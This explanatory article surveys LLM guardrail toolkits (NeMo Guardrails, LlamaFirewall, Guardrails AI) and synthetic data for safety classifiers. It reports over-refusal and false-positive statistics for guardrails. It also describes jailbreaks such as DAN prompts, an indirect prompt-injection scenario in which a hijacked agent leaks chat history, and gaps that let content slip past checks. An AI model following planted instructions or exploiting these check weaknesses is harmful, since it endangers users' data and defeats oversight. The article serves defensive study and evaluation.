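# Guardrail toolkits for LLM applications and synthetic adversarial data for safety tuning

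## What guardrails are and how they are measured

A large language model (LLM) produces text in reply to text, and most chatbots and coding assistants now run on one. Developers who want to keep an LLM from giving harmful or unwanted answers can train it to refuse, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine what it writes), or they can leave the weights unchanged and put checks around the model while it runs.

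A *guardrail* is a check outside the model's weights that allows, blocks or changes a language model's input or output. *Safety tuning* is further training of a model on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Both must deal with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts or conversations designed to make a model produce content that its safeguards should prevent. Much of the data for safety tuning, and for the classifiers that serve as guardrails, is now *synthetic*, meaning that it was written by a model instead of collected from people. Guardrail toolkits are software for arranging the checks; *guardscope* (2026), a study of run-time controls in AI agents, describes them as defining sequences of checks around the call to the model.

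### Why developers add their own checks

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu et al., 2023), the paper on NVIDIA's open-source toolkit of the same name, distinguishes embedded rails from programmable rails, where a "rail" is a single guardrail rule or check. Embedded rails are trained into the model. They are general and hard for users to change at run time, and with the usual methods of 2023, each one required a large set of human-rated responses. Developers write programmable rails themselves, can read them, and can keep them when they switch models.

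Most application developers rarely have this choice. They rent a closed model that they can seldom retrain, and it comes with the provider's content filter, whose definitions they cannot change. They may also need rules that no provider would think of. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), written at JPMorgan Chase, gives the example of a bank's customer chatbot, which must be polite, as any commercial model is, but must also never give financial advice or answer in a language outside its remit. Getting the chatbot to write computer code is not harmful in the ordinary sense, but the bank may want to treat the attempt as an attack. A provider could hardly train a general model to follow that rule, because other customers want it to write code.

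Programmable rails do not make safety tuning redundant. Rebedea and colleagues recommend combining them with embedded rails and, where possible, not relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety rules.

### One message through the stack

Suppose a customer types a question into the bank's assistant. An input check screens the message first. If the check flags it, the application can return a stock refusal without calling the model. Otherwise, the model answers or, because of its safety tuning, declines. An output check then screens the response, often together with the question, and either releases it or replaces it with a message such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that".

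An attacker therefore has to get past the model as well as the checks. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and comparison of jailbreak guardrails, write this as a condition with two parts. Let P be the prompt, R the model's response and G the attacker's harmful goal. A jailbreak succeeds if and only if

Assess(guardrail, X) = allow **and** Judge(R, G) = true,

where X is P for an input check and R for an output check. In a stack with both, both must allow.

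The measured success rate depends on how the judge scores answers, which the formula doesn't show. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each answer from 1 to 5 for how harmful and detailed it was, and counted only a 5 as success, so a harmful answer that scored 4 counted as a failed attack. A lower threshold could have raised the success rates they report and could not have lowered them.

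### Where a check acts and what it consists of

A check can run before, during or after generation. A check that runs before generation can use only the prompt, and a skilled attacker can hide a prompt's purpose in innocent-looking text. But such a check is quick, and the model does not have to answer any prompt the check blocks.

Checks during generation read the model's internal activations or gradients as it processes the prompt. They can detect signs that the text alone does not show, but developers who rent a closed model can't use them because only the company that runs it has access to its internals.

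A check that runs after generation can examine the actual answer, and harmful instructions are often easier to recognise than a disguised request for them. Output checks take longer, though, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that they use more computation than input checks because they wait for the model and process more data. Some methods add to both the time and the computation by altering the prompt in several ways, having the model answer each version, and comparing the results.

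The simplest guardrails are rules, such as keyword lists and patterns for phone numbers or email addresses. They take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see what triggered a rule, but they miss any phrasing their author did not foresee.

Trained classifiers learn to tell harmful text from harmless text using examples, so they generalise better when suitable examples are available. Wang and colleagues group statistical tests with these classifiers. One such test measures perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. It catches attacks that append strings of gibberish but misses fluent ones.

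The most expensive option is to use another language model as a judge. It can summarise what the user seems to want before judging the request, and it can give reasons for its decision. This category overlaps with classifiers, because guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard are language models trained to work as classifiers. Wang and colleagues group them with language models. The kind of check mostly doesn't depend on the stage at which it runs, except that checks during generation are nearly always classifiers or statistical tests, because there is no text yet for a keyword rule or a judge to read.

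### Five measures

Wang and colleagues assess guardrails on security, efficiency and utility, with five measures between them.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that pass every layer and obtain a harmful answer |
| Guardrail pass rate | Share of attacks that the guardrail itself labels safe, whether or not the model then refuses |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks |
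| Added delay | Average response time with the guardrail minus average response time without it |
| Added memory | Peak GPU memory with the guardrail minus peak GPU memory without it |

Guardrail pass rate can be much higher than attack success rate because the model may refuse prompts that the guardrail lets through. In the comparison, Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard labelled all 315 harmful Bengali prompts safe, a pass rate of 100%, but only 4.4% of them succeeded against the model behind it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate was also 4.4% without any guardrail. Someone who saw only the attack success rate would wrongly credit the guardrail for attacks that the model itself resisted.

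A pass rate can also make a guardrail look more useful than it is. A guardrail that catches only attacks the model would have refused anyway can have a low pass rate but adds no protection. Its contribution is the drop in attack success from the unguarded model's baseline, which can't be measured if a paper omits that baseline. Wang and colleagues ran three guard models (Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner) as both input checks and output checks. For the output checks, the pass rate and the attack success rate are identical, because a pass means the guardrail missed harmful content in the answer. The pass rates of input and output checks are therefore not directly comparable.

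Usage also varies between papers. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override an application's instructions), counts an attack as successful if it gets past the detector, whatever the model does next. This definition sensibly isolates the detector, but in the table's terms the resulting figure is a pass rate.

The delay a guardrail adds can be negative when an input check blocks an attack, because the user gets the stock refusal sooner than the model could have finished an answer.

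False positives are the hardest of the five to measure, because the rate depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. One of Shire and Kim's detectors scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data by F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The same detector blocked roughly a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, drawn from public collections. With most classifiers, the developer can choose the score above which to block a prompt. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, and none got the false positive rate on those prompts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or better; the best averaged 22.6%. They chose the prompts as a stress test, and ordinary traffic would produce fewer errors.

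*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests by the model or its guardrails. A guardrail's false positives are only part of it, and measuring the model's part requires a separate label for refusal. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The reply is harmless whether the model explains how or declines to discuss violence, so a classifier that labels only harm cannot distinguish the two replies.

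In general, a guardrail cannot bring both kinds of error to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for models that can output any finite text. A program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide, for each possible output, whether it breaks the policy. Some policies meet that condition. The proof gives no error rates, so they still have to be measured for any real guardrail.

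### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, a guardrail with a 1% false positive rate can block far more harmless messages than attacks. For example, a hypothetical application receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its guardrail catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages. It therefore stops 90 attacks but also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 blocks are correct.

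Even if the guardrail caught all 100 attacks, only 1% of its blocks would be correct. For half its blocks to be correct at the original catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000.

The invented numbers are plausible. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sampled prompts from users of OpenAI's models and found that 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. These figures are old, and they measure kinds of content, not jailbreaks. Shire and Kim used the measured error rates of one of their own detectors to calculate what share of its alarms would be correct. With 90 harmless messages to every 10 attacks, the share would be 89.3%, but with 999 harmless messages to every attack, it would be only 7.0%.

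Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on which harmless cases are in the test, so a precision figure means little unless the tester says which ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of difficult ones. With attacks at 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

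How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what an alarm triggers. *PromptShield* (2025) doubts that any model provider would want a detector that caught 22.8% of attacks if it also wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use. An alarm can also trigger a milder response than a block. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that in telephone fraud, a call back before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than cutting off routine calls would. A false alarm does even less harm if it only sends the message to a second, more careful check.

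### Why models now write the training data

Rare attacks are also a problem for training classifiers, which need examples of what they should catch. Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates, with details such as the narrator and the kind of text varied at random. Jailbreaks are scarce too. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) searched two large logs of real chatbot conversations and found 16,850 adversarial prompts, which wrap a request in a jailbreak instead of stating it directly as a *vanilla* prompt does.

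*Red teaming* is deliberately attacking a system, using people or models, to find its failures. People can write attacks on demand, but slowly. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) says that hand-written test cases are expensive, which limits their number and diversity. In its experiment, one language model wrote test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies.

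Labelling is also slow, and people disagree about the labels. Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each item in their test set. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether a response was harmful, and 0.72 on whether the model had refused.

Frontier laboratories presumably hold the most safety data, but *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes the safety training data of all frontier models as closed, even for models with downloadable weights. Rao and colleagues list ten existing moderation tools beside their own, two of which had published their training data.

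OpenAI's team got mixed results from its early use of synthetic data. Adding 69,000 templated examples, some about real groups of people and some about objects such as blankets, raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 (measured as the area under the precision-recall curve, where the maximum is 1). But adding unchecked synthetic text, twice the size of the labelled training set, made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that noise hurts once a team already has plenty of good labels.

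Lakara and colleagues address the case where an organisation, such as a bank, has a new rule but no labelled data for it. A generator model writes violations of the rule, starting from real harmless queries and a written definition. Another model tries to tell the generator's messages from real ones and explains its guesses. An optimiser uses those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, and the loop repeats until the gains become negligible or it reaches a set number of rounds.

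Gemma-3-1B, a very small language model, was trained on 500 real harmless queries and 500 synthetic attacks to detect prompt injection in a financial search tool. On 581 real messages labelled by people, it reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe messages) of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the much larger GPT-5.2 working from a prompt. Training on data from a single pass of the generator, without the loop, gave 0.86. A second guardrail, trained to detect off-topic questions, scored only 0.66. The untrained Gemma had slightly higher accuracy on that task, 77% compared with 76%, but 154 of the 200 test messages were safe, so a guardrail that labelled every message safe would also have scored 77%.

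Shire and Kim found a limit to reducing false positives by writing extra training prompts. They retrained a detector with 419 additional harmless prompts, written to include the language of security and attacks. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written the same way, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts from public collections.

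## NeMo Guardrails: dialogue rules enforced at run time

A developer who has no examples to train a classifier on can still write rules. NeMo Guardrails runs these rules in a program between the user and the model. The application sends each message to this program, which determines the state of the conversation, what should happen next and what, if anything, to ask the model. NVIDIA says that adding it to an application requires only minimal code changes.

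Chatbot designers used programs of this kind, called *dialogue managers*, before LLMs. In advance, a designer listed every intention a user might have, every state the conversation could reach and every reply. Software matched each message to a listed intention and looked up what to do. Rebedea and colleagues describe these chatbots as tightly controlled but rigid, and laborious to design and update. NeMo Guardrails keeps the dialogue manager but has an LLM fill in what the designer left out.

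### A rule in Colang

Developers write the rules in Colang, a modelling language that mixes English phrases with Python-like syntax. This rule, in Colang 1.0, tells a bank's assistant to decline political questions:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the finance minister doing a good job?"
  "Which party has the best plan for mortgages?"
```

define flow decline politics
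  user ask about politics
  bot decline political question
  bot offer banking help

define bot decline political question
  "I can't discuss politics."
```

A *canonical form* is a short phrase that stands for the meaning of a message. `ask about politics` is the canonical form for the three sample questions under it and for any other question with a similar meaning. A *flow* lists canonical forms in the order they should occur. In this flow, a political question leads to a refusal and then an offer of help. The last block fixes the wording of the refusal, but the offer has no fixed wording, so an LLM writes it.

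Canonical forms resemble the intents in older dialogue managers, but those systems had to choose from a fixed list. In NeMo Guardrails, an LLM writes the canonical form for each new message and can write one the developer never defined. The developer's own forms only guide the LLM as examples in the prompt.

The toolkit finds those examples in a vector database of the developer's sample messages, flows and replies. The database represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

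### From question to reply

Suppose a customer types a question that the rule does not contain, such as "Would a change of government be good for savers?" The runtime, the program that interprets Colang, handles the question in three stages, each of which may need an LLM call.

The runtime first has the LLM name the customer's intent. It searches the database for the stored examples most similar to the question and puts them in a prompt. Rebedea and colleagues print one such prompt, written for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. It contains a general description of the assistant, a sample conversation in Colang, the five most similar examples with their canonical forms, and the conversation so far. The LLM continues the pattern and ideally writes `ask about politics`. The runtime sets the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 0.

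The runtime then chooses a step. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains that if a flow matches the canonical form, the flow determines the step and the runtime does not need the LLM. Here the flow leads to `decline political question` and then to `offer banking help`.

The runtime then copies the refusal from the rule. To write the offer of help, it calls the LLM again, with similar stored replies as examples and a temperature of 0.7 or 1 so that the wording can vary. A cautious bank would set the exact wording of the offer in advance too, since an LLM that has just read a question about the government could return to the subject.

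The customer's question therefore takes two LLM calls. It would take one if the bank had written both replies in advance, and three if no flow had matched and the LLM had to write the reply too. Even one call can cause a noticeable delay. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Core Colang Concepts*, identifying the intent behind a greeting took 0.48 seconds and used 524 tokens (words or parts of words).

### When no flow matches

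If the canonical form matches no flow, the runtime retrieves the most similar flows and gives them to the LLM as examples, and the LLM generates the next step. Rebedea and colleagues describe a travel assistant whose developer wrote a flow for booking bus tickets. When a customer asks for a flight, the LLM should generate a similar flow for flights. With an older dialogue manager, a designer would have had to add flights first.

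The same flexibility makes Colang rules less reliable than program code. In ordinary code, a condition such as "if the topic is politics" always gives the same result for the same topic value. A Colang flow is just as strict once it starts, but whether it starts depends on how an LLM interprets the message. If a customer asks, "Would the opposition's mortgage plan lower my payments?", the LLM might write `ask about mortgage payments`, and the politics flow would not run. If the bank has no flow for mortgage payments either, the LLM decides how to respond and may well answer the question.

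*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), a review of guardrail methods, describes the toolkit's effectiveness as closely tied to which examples this nearest-neighbour search returns. A developer who finds a missed question can add it to the samples under `ask about politics`. This should help with that question and similar ones, but it may not help with the next unusual phrasing.

### Moderation, fact-checking and hallucination rails

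Flows can also call Python functions. Rebedea and colleagues use these calls to run a set of safety checks, which they name "execution rails". Each check prompts an LLM with a yes-or-no question. NVIDIA's current documentation uses the term more narrowly, for checks on the tools and other custom actions that an application runs.

NeMo Guardrails has two moderation rails. The input rail prompts the LLM to judge whether the user's message would lead a language model to break its moderation policies. The output rail prompts the LLM to judge whether the assistant's response is legal, ethical and harmless. If either check fails, the sample flows remove the response and notify the user that the message breaks the moderation policy.

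In the published code for the output rail, a response fails only if the LLM's reply contains the letters "no", so an empty reply or one that reads "unclear" counts as approval.

The fact-checking rail is for applications that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). It gives the LLM the retrieved text and the assistant's response, and instructs it to judge whether the text supports the response without using any other information. The sample flow replaces an unsupported answer with a message that the assistant does not know the answer.

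The hallucination rail works without documents. It has the model answer the same question several times at a high temperature, then asks an LLM whether the last answer agrees with the others. A model that is making something up will probably make up something different each time. The check can't catch a false claim that the model repeats consistently. The sample flow treats this check as weaker evidence than the other checks, so it keeps the answer and adds a warning that it may be wrong.

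### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested the dialogue rules on a public collection of banking questions. They turned its 77 intentions into canonical forms, wrote simple flows for them, and ran the system on 231 questions, at most three for each intention. Some LLMs wrote a canonical form with the right meaning but different wording, which an exact comparison counts as an error, so the team also tried accepting forms similar enough to one of the developer's.

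| Model | Correct intent, exact match | Correct intent, similarity match | Correct next step, similarity match |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 76% | not reported | not reported |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% | 73% |
| Dolly v2 3B | 32% | 62% | 64% |

Similarity matching nearly doubled the score of gpt-3.5-turbo, so many of its apparent errors were differences in wording. The best model still chose the wrong next step for about one question in six. Telling 77 kinds of banking question apart is harder than telling politics from banking, so a rule against politics might do better. But each time a blocking rule misses a question, the assistant may answer it.

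Accuracy also rose with the number of stored examples. With exact matching, text-davinci-003 named 77% of the intentions correctly when the database held all the available examples, 65% when it held three per intention, and 50% when it held one. So the three sample lines in the bank's rule are about the minimum a developer should write.

The team tested the moderation rails on 200 prompts from two of Anthropic's public datasets. Half were harmful prompts that human raters had marked as most successful at drawing out bad responses, and half were ordinary requests for help. Without rails, gpt-3.5-turbo declined 93% of the harmful prompts. With both rails, the system blocked close to 99% of them, along with 2% of the ordinary requests.

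The older text-davinci-003 had more room to improve, as it declined only 24% of the harmful prompts on its own. Adding the input rail raised this to 87%, and using both rails raised it to 97%. The share of helpful requests blocked rose from zero to 3% with the input rail and 5% with both. Asking an LLM a simple question can evidently make up for much of the missing safety tuning.

These figures are weak evidence of how the rails would perform against a determined attacker. The harmful prompts were *static* attacks, taken from an existing collection and not revised to get past the rails. That made them easier to block than *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker sees the refusal, changes the prompt and tries again. The helpful prompts were also easy for the rails to handle, because they were genuine requests for help rather than harmless questions chosen to look dangerous.

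The fact-checking test used passages, questions and answers from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset. To create wrong answers, the team had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct ones into similar answers that the passage did not support. On an equal mix of supported and unsupported answers, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo each judged about 80% correctly, where guessing would score 50%. gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported answers, and text-davinci-003 was better at accepting supported ones. A developer who deletes every answer that fails the check would also delete some correct ones.

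The hallucination test used only 20 questions, all with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. text-davinci-003 never indicated that it could not answer, and the rail caught 70% of its responses. gpt-3.5-turbo declined or hedged on 65% of the questions without the rail and reached about 95% with it. Because every question was unanswerable, the test could not measure how often the rail would cast doubt on a true answer.

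### What the rules cost in 2023

Rebedea and colleagues estimate that applying the dialogue rules costs about three times as much and takes about three times as long as an ordinary call to the model. The runtime has to make its calls one after another because it can't choose the next step until it has identified the user's intent. The estimate covers only the three dialogue stages. Each of the two moderation rails would add a call, and the hallucination rail would generate several extra answers and add a call to compare them.

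The team advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety, and describe their example applications as demonstrations that developers should customise and strengthen before use. NVIDIA still similarly warns that the built-in rails may not suit a given product.

A later NVIDIA test, described in *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, supports the caution. NVIDIA used Garak, an open-source scanner that runs a standard set of attacks, to test a sample company chatbot built on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One of the scans ran in December 2023, according to its log, *garak run*. NVIDIA scanned the bare model, then added general instructions in the prompt, dialogue rails and moderation rails in turn.

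With everything switched on, the chatbot resisted every attack in nine of the 12 categories. But it resisted only 52.7% of "DAN" prompts, which ask a model to play a character that has no rules, even though these were well-known, static jailbreaks. The 99% from the moderation test doesn't carry over to prompts that wrap a request in a jailbreak.

Most of the improvement against requests to generate malware came from the general instructions, a few sentences in the prompt that need no toolkit. The bare model resisted 50.2% of these attacks, and the instructions alone raised this to 92.2%. Adding dialogue rails raised it to 93.7%, and adding moderation raised it to 100%. Dialogue rails helped more against DAN prompts, raising resistance from 40.7% to 61.3%.

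Resistance to DAN prompts then fell to 52.7% when NVIDIA added moderation, even though a check that only removes responses should not let more attacks through. The fall may come from chance variation between runs or from how the scanner scores the message that replaces a blocked response. NVIDIA did not test whether any of these configurations blocked legitimate requests.

### The toolkit in 2026

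NVIDIA has since added ways to reduce the number of calls. In 2023 Rebedea and colleagues were investigating whether one call could handle all three stages, and developers can now turn on a mode in which the LLM predicts the intent, the next step and the reply together. If a flow matches the predicted intent, the runtime still follows the flow and ignores the LLM's choice of step, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. If the single call fails, the runtime can fall back on separate ones. Another setting skips the LLM in the first stage and matches the message to the nearest stored example. That should save a call, but recognising what the user means then depends entirely on the stored examples.

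Colang itself has changed more slowly. Colang 2.0 is a complete rewrite that can run several flows at once and carry out actions without pausing the rest of the conversation. According to *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*, a copy of an earlier release note, it was expected to leave beta and become the default in version 0.11.0. The toolkit has reached 0.24.1, but NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still lists Colang 2.0 as a beta and Colang 1.0 as the default. Developers can't yet use all of the built-in rails from Colang 2.0.

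Most of the newer work concerns checks that need no dialogue rules. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* divides rails into five types by where they act. Input and output rails screen messages and responses and can also alter them, for example by masking a telephone number. Dialogue rails are the flows. Retrieval rails screen retrieved documents before the model reads them. Execution rails check a tool's inputs and outputs, which matters for agents that act on a user's behalf. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a version that applies such checks at a gateway through which agents call their tools, so developers define the rails once for many tools.

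Input rails can run in parallel with one another, and so can output rails. The user then waits roughly as long as the slowest check takes. This works best when the checks are independent and spend most of their time waiting for other services. NVIDIA advises against running rails in parallel if they alter the input. If one rail masks an account number while another checks the message, the result can depend on which finishes first.

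A newer engine, IORails, is built to run checks quickly. It can also have the model start answering before the input checks finish, a method NVIDIA calls speculative generation. If the checks find a problem, the engine discards the answer. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the application wastes some computation on those and hides the delay of the input check on the rest. The output rails still run before the user sees anything. The method is experimental and does not yet work for streamed answers. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, it arrived in version 0.22.0, which GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) dates to 22 May 2026.

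IORails, the faster engine, does not run dialogue rails. If a configuration contains them, the toolkit issues a warning and uses the older engine instead. A bank that relies on the politics flow therefore cannot use IORails unless it finds another way to decline political questions.

Output rails are harder to apply when an answer is streamed, meaning shown to the user as the model writes it. Waiting to check the complete answer would remove the benefit of streaming, so NVIDIA's sample configuration checks 200 tokens at a time, with another 50 as context. A harmful answer whose parts look innocent could pass such a check more easily than a check of the whole answer.

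Version 0.24.0 also handles malfunctioning checks more strictly, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Rails can now return an explicit decision to allow, block or change a message, and the toolkit no longer automatically converts true-or-false values and numbers into decisions. If the toolkit can't interpret a content-safety model's reply, it reports an error instead of treating the check as passed. If an output check fails to run on a streamed answer in IORails, the engine blocks the text. A request for a check that can't run on the supplied messages now also returns an error, whereas earlier versions silently reported a pass. An evaluation that measures only how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless text would miss all of these faults.

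### NVIDIA's measurements of delay and detection

The toolkit includes an evaluation tool that runs a set of test conversations through a chosen configuration and records delay, token use and compliance with the developer's policies. NVIDIA used it on its sample company chatbot, this time with Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than the guard models around it. The test set had 215 interactions, about a tenth of them with more than one turn. An LLM compares each response with the expected one, and NVIDIA advises developers to check part of its judgements by hand. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* gives these results, which are the vendor's own:

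| Configuration | Average response time | 95th percentile | Tokens per second | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 112.9 | 75.0% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 101.2 | 83.0% |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 99.0 | 89.1% |
| Plus topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.7 | 98.9% |

The full set of checks added 0.53 seconds, or 58%, to the average response time. Content moderation caused most of the delay, perhaps because it checks both the input and the output. The printed configuration does not turn on parallel execution, which might reduce the delay. Keeping the delay this short depends on small, specialised guard models. When asked about delay in VentureBeat's *Nvidia boosts agentic AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's Briski recalls that developers previously used larger LLMs as guardrails.

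The chatbot complied with 75% of the policy tests before NVIDIA added any guardrails, because the model had its own safety tuning and instructions in the prompt. The guardrails therefore reduced the share of missed violations from about 25% to about 1%. Each guardrail's contribution is less clear. Topic control produced the largest gain, almost ten percentage points, but NVIDIA always added it last and chose the mix of test conversations. The gain would have been smaller with fewer off-topic questions. NVIDIA gives no separate false positive rate, so a developer can't tell from the table how many legitimate questions the chatbot would refuse.

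NVIDIA says on its product page that running five rails in parallel adds about half a second. It gives the improvement in compliance as 1.4 times in one place and 1.5 times in another. NVIDIA does not describe the test, so these figures are weaker evidence than the table.

Neither result updates the 2023 estimate that the toolkit triples cost and delay, because that estimate was for dialogue rules and none of the four configurations in the table contains a Colang flow. A bank that only wants to keep its assistant off politics could instead use the topic classifier in the table, which added 0.08 seconds to the average response. A bank that also wants to control what the assistant does next, such as making it ask for identification before discussing an account, would need a flow.

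## LlamaFirewall and Guardrails AI: stacks of separate checks

LlamaFirewall and Guardrails AI are toolkits for the many developers who want to check a model's inputs and outputs but don't need to control the course of the conversation. Neither has anything like a Colang flow. Each runs a list of separate checks, and a developer can add or remove one without rewriting the others.

Meta released LlamaFirewall as open-source software in April 2025 and uses it in its own products. It protects *agents*, which are LLMs that act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*. This is more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot that only writes text, because the agent can leak private data or send money to a stranger.

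### What each LlamaFirewall component reads

LlamaFirewall calls its checks scanners, and the developer assigns them to kinds of message. A configuration with two of them, put together from the examples in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, looks like this:

```
LlamaFirewall(scanners={
    Role.USER: [ScannerType.PROMPT_GUARD],
    Role.ASSISTANT: [ScannerType.AGENT_ALIGNMENT],
})
```

Each scan returns a decision to allow or block, with a reason and a score.

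PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks the user's messages and the text that tools return for the recognisable phrasing of a jailbreak, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues explain in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that the first version was also meant to catch subtler attempts to redirect an agent. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted, so Meta narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2's training data combines harmless text with collected attacks, newly generated synthetic ones, and attacks from red teaming earlier versions.

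The classifier comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. On Meta's private English test set, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the larger model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and the smaller one 88.7%, compared with 21.2% for the first version.

PromptGuard reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer text and scanning the pieces in parallel, which saves time, but each additional piece raises the chance of a false alarm. A 10,000-token web page makes 20 pieces. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the scanner would flag about 18% of harmless pages of that length.

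AlignmentCheck prompts a large LLM to review each step the agent takes. The prompt contains the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps, and its latest action and stated reasoning. The LLM judges whether that action serves the request. Its instructions favour letting the agent continue. The LLM should pass an action that is loosely related to the request or has no effect, such as waiting, and should assume that nothing is wrong when in doubt.

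AlignmentCheck is not shown tool outputs, because text planted in them to mislead the agent could also mislead the LLM that checks it. The agent may still repeat some of that text in its reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues suggest running PromptGuard over AlignmentCheck's input too. They describe AlignmentCheck as experimental.

It also needs a capable model. In one example, an agent drops a shopping task to list saved apartments. All six Llama models that reviewed the step flagged it, but the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, did so for the wrong reason, describing the action as a search for product numbers.

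CodeShield checks the code that an agent writes for more than 50 known kinds of security weakness, using fixed rules instead of a language model. It works as a *cascade*: a first layer scans all the code in about 60 milliseconds and passes anything suspicious to a more thorough layer, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's production use, the first layer settles about 90% of cases. In a test on LLM-written code labelled by hand, 96% of CodeShield's warnings were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure samples.

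Developers can add scanners of their own by writing a text pattern or a prompt for an LLM.

### A beach trip

Suppose someone asks an agent to plan a five-day beach trip for under $2,000 and to build a small web page for searching the shortlisted hotels by town. A review site the agent visits contains hidden instructions for the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send the summary to an attacker's website.

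PromptGuard scans the page as it arrives. If it flags the hidden text, LlamaFirewall drops the page and the agent can plan the trip from other sources. If PromptGuard misses the text, the agent may begin summarising the chat. AlignmentCheck then compares this step with the request for a beach trip and, if it detects the mismatch, stops the agent before anything is sent.

The agent then writes the search page. It copies a database query from a popular programming post. The query inserts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a malicious visitor could use the search box to send commands to the database. PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck detect nothing, because the post isn't malicious and the agent is doing what the user asked. CodeShield rejects the query, and the agent rewrites it until it passes.

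For some risks, the stack therefore has only one check. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* matches five risks to the scanners that cover them. CodeShield is the only scanner that covers code that is insecure by accident, and AlignmentCheck is the only one that covers planted instructions that don't sound like a jailbreak, such as a travel site's polite request for the customer's passport scans.

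### What the combination adds

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks and accompanying attacks. They used stored records of ten models from the original 2024 AgentDojo paper, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, rather than running agents themselves. Each model had attempted the tasks once without an attack and once with a malicious instruction in a tool's output.

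The team replayed these records through the scanners. If either scanner raised an alarm at any point, they counted a successful attack as stopped and a completed harmless task as failed. AlignmentCheck ran on Llama 4 Maverick.

| Checks | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
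| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck was the best single check. Adding PromptGuard stopped about 11 more attacks per 1,000 and lost about four more completed tasks per 1,000, which is a good trade. The stack as a whole reduced completed tasks by about 50 per 1,000, a little over a tenth of those the agents completed without it. AlignmentCheck caused nearly all of that loss.

The two scanners also tended to miss the same attacks. PromptGuard caught 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck missed. If their errors had been unrelated, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded against both, instead of 1.75%.

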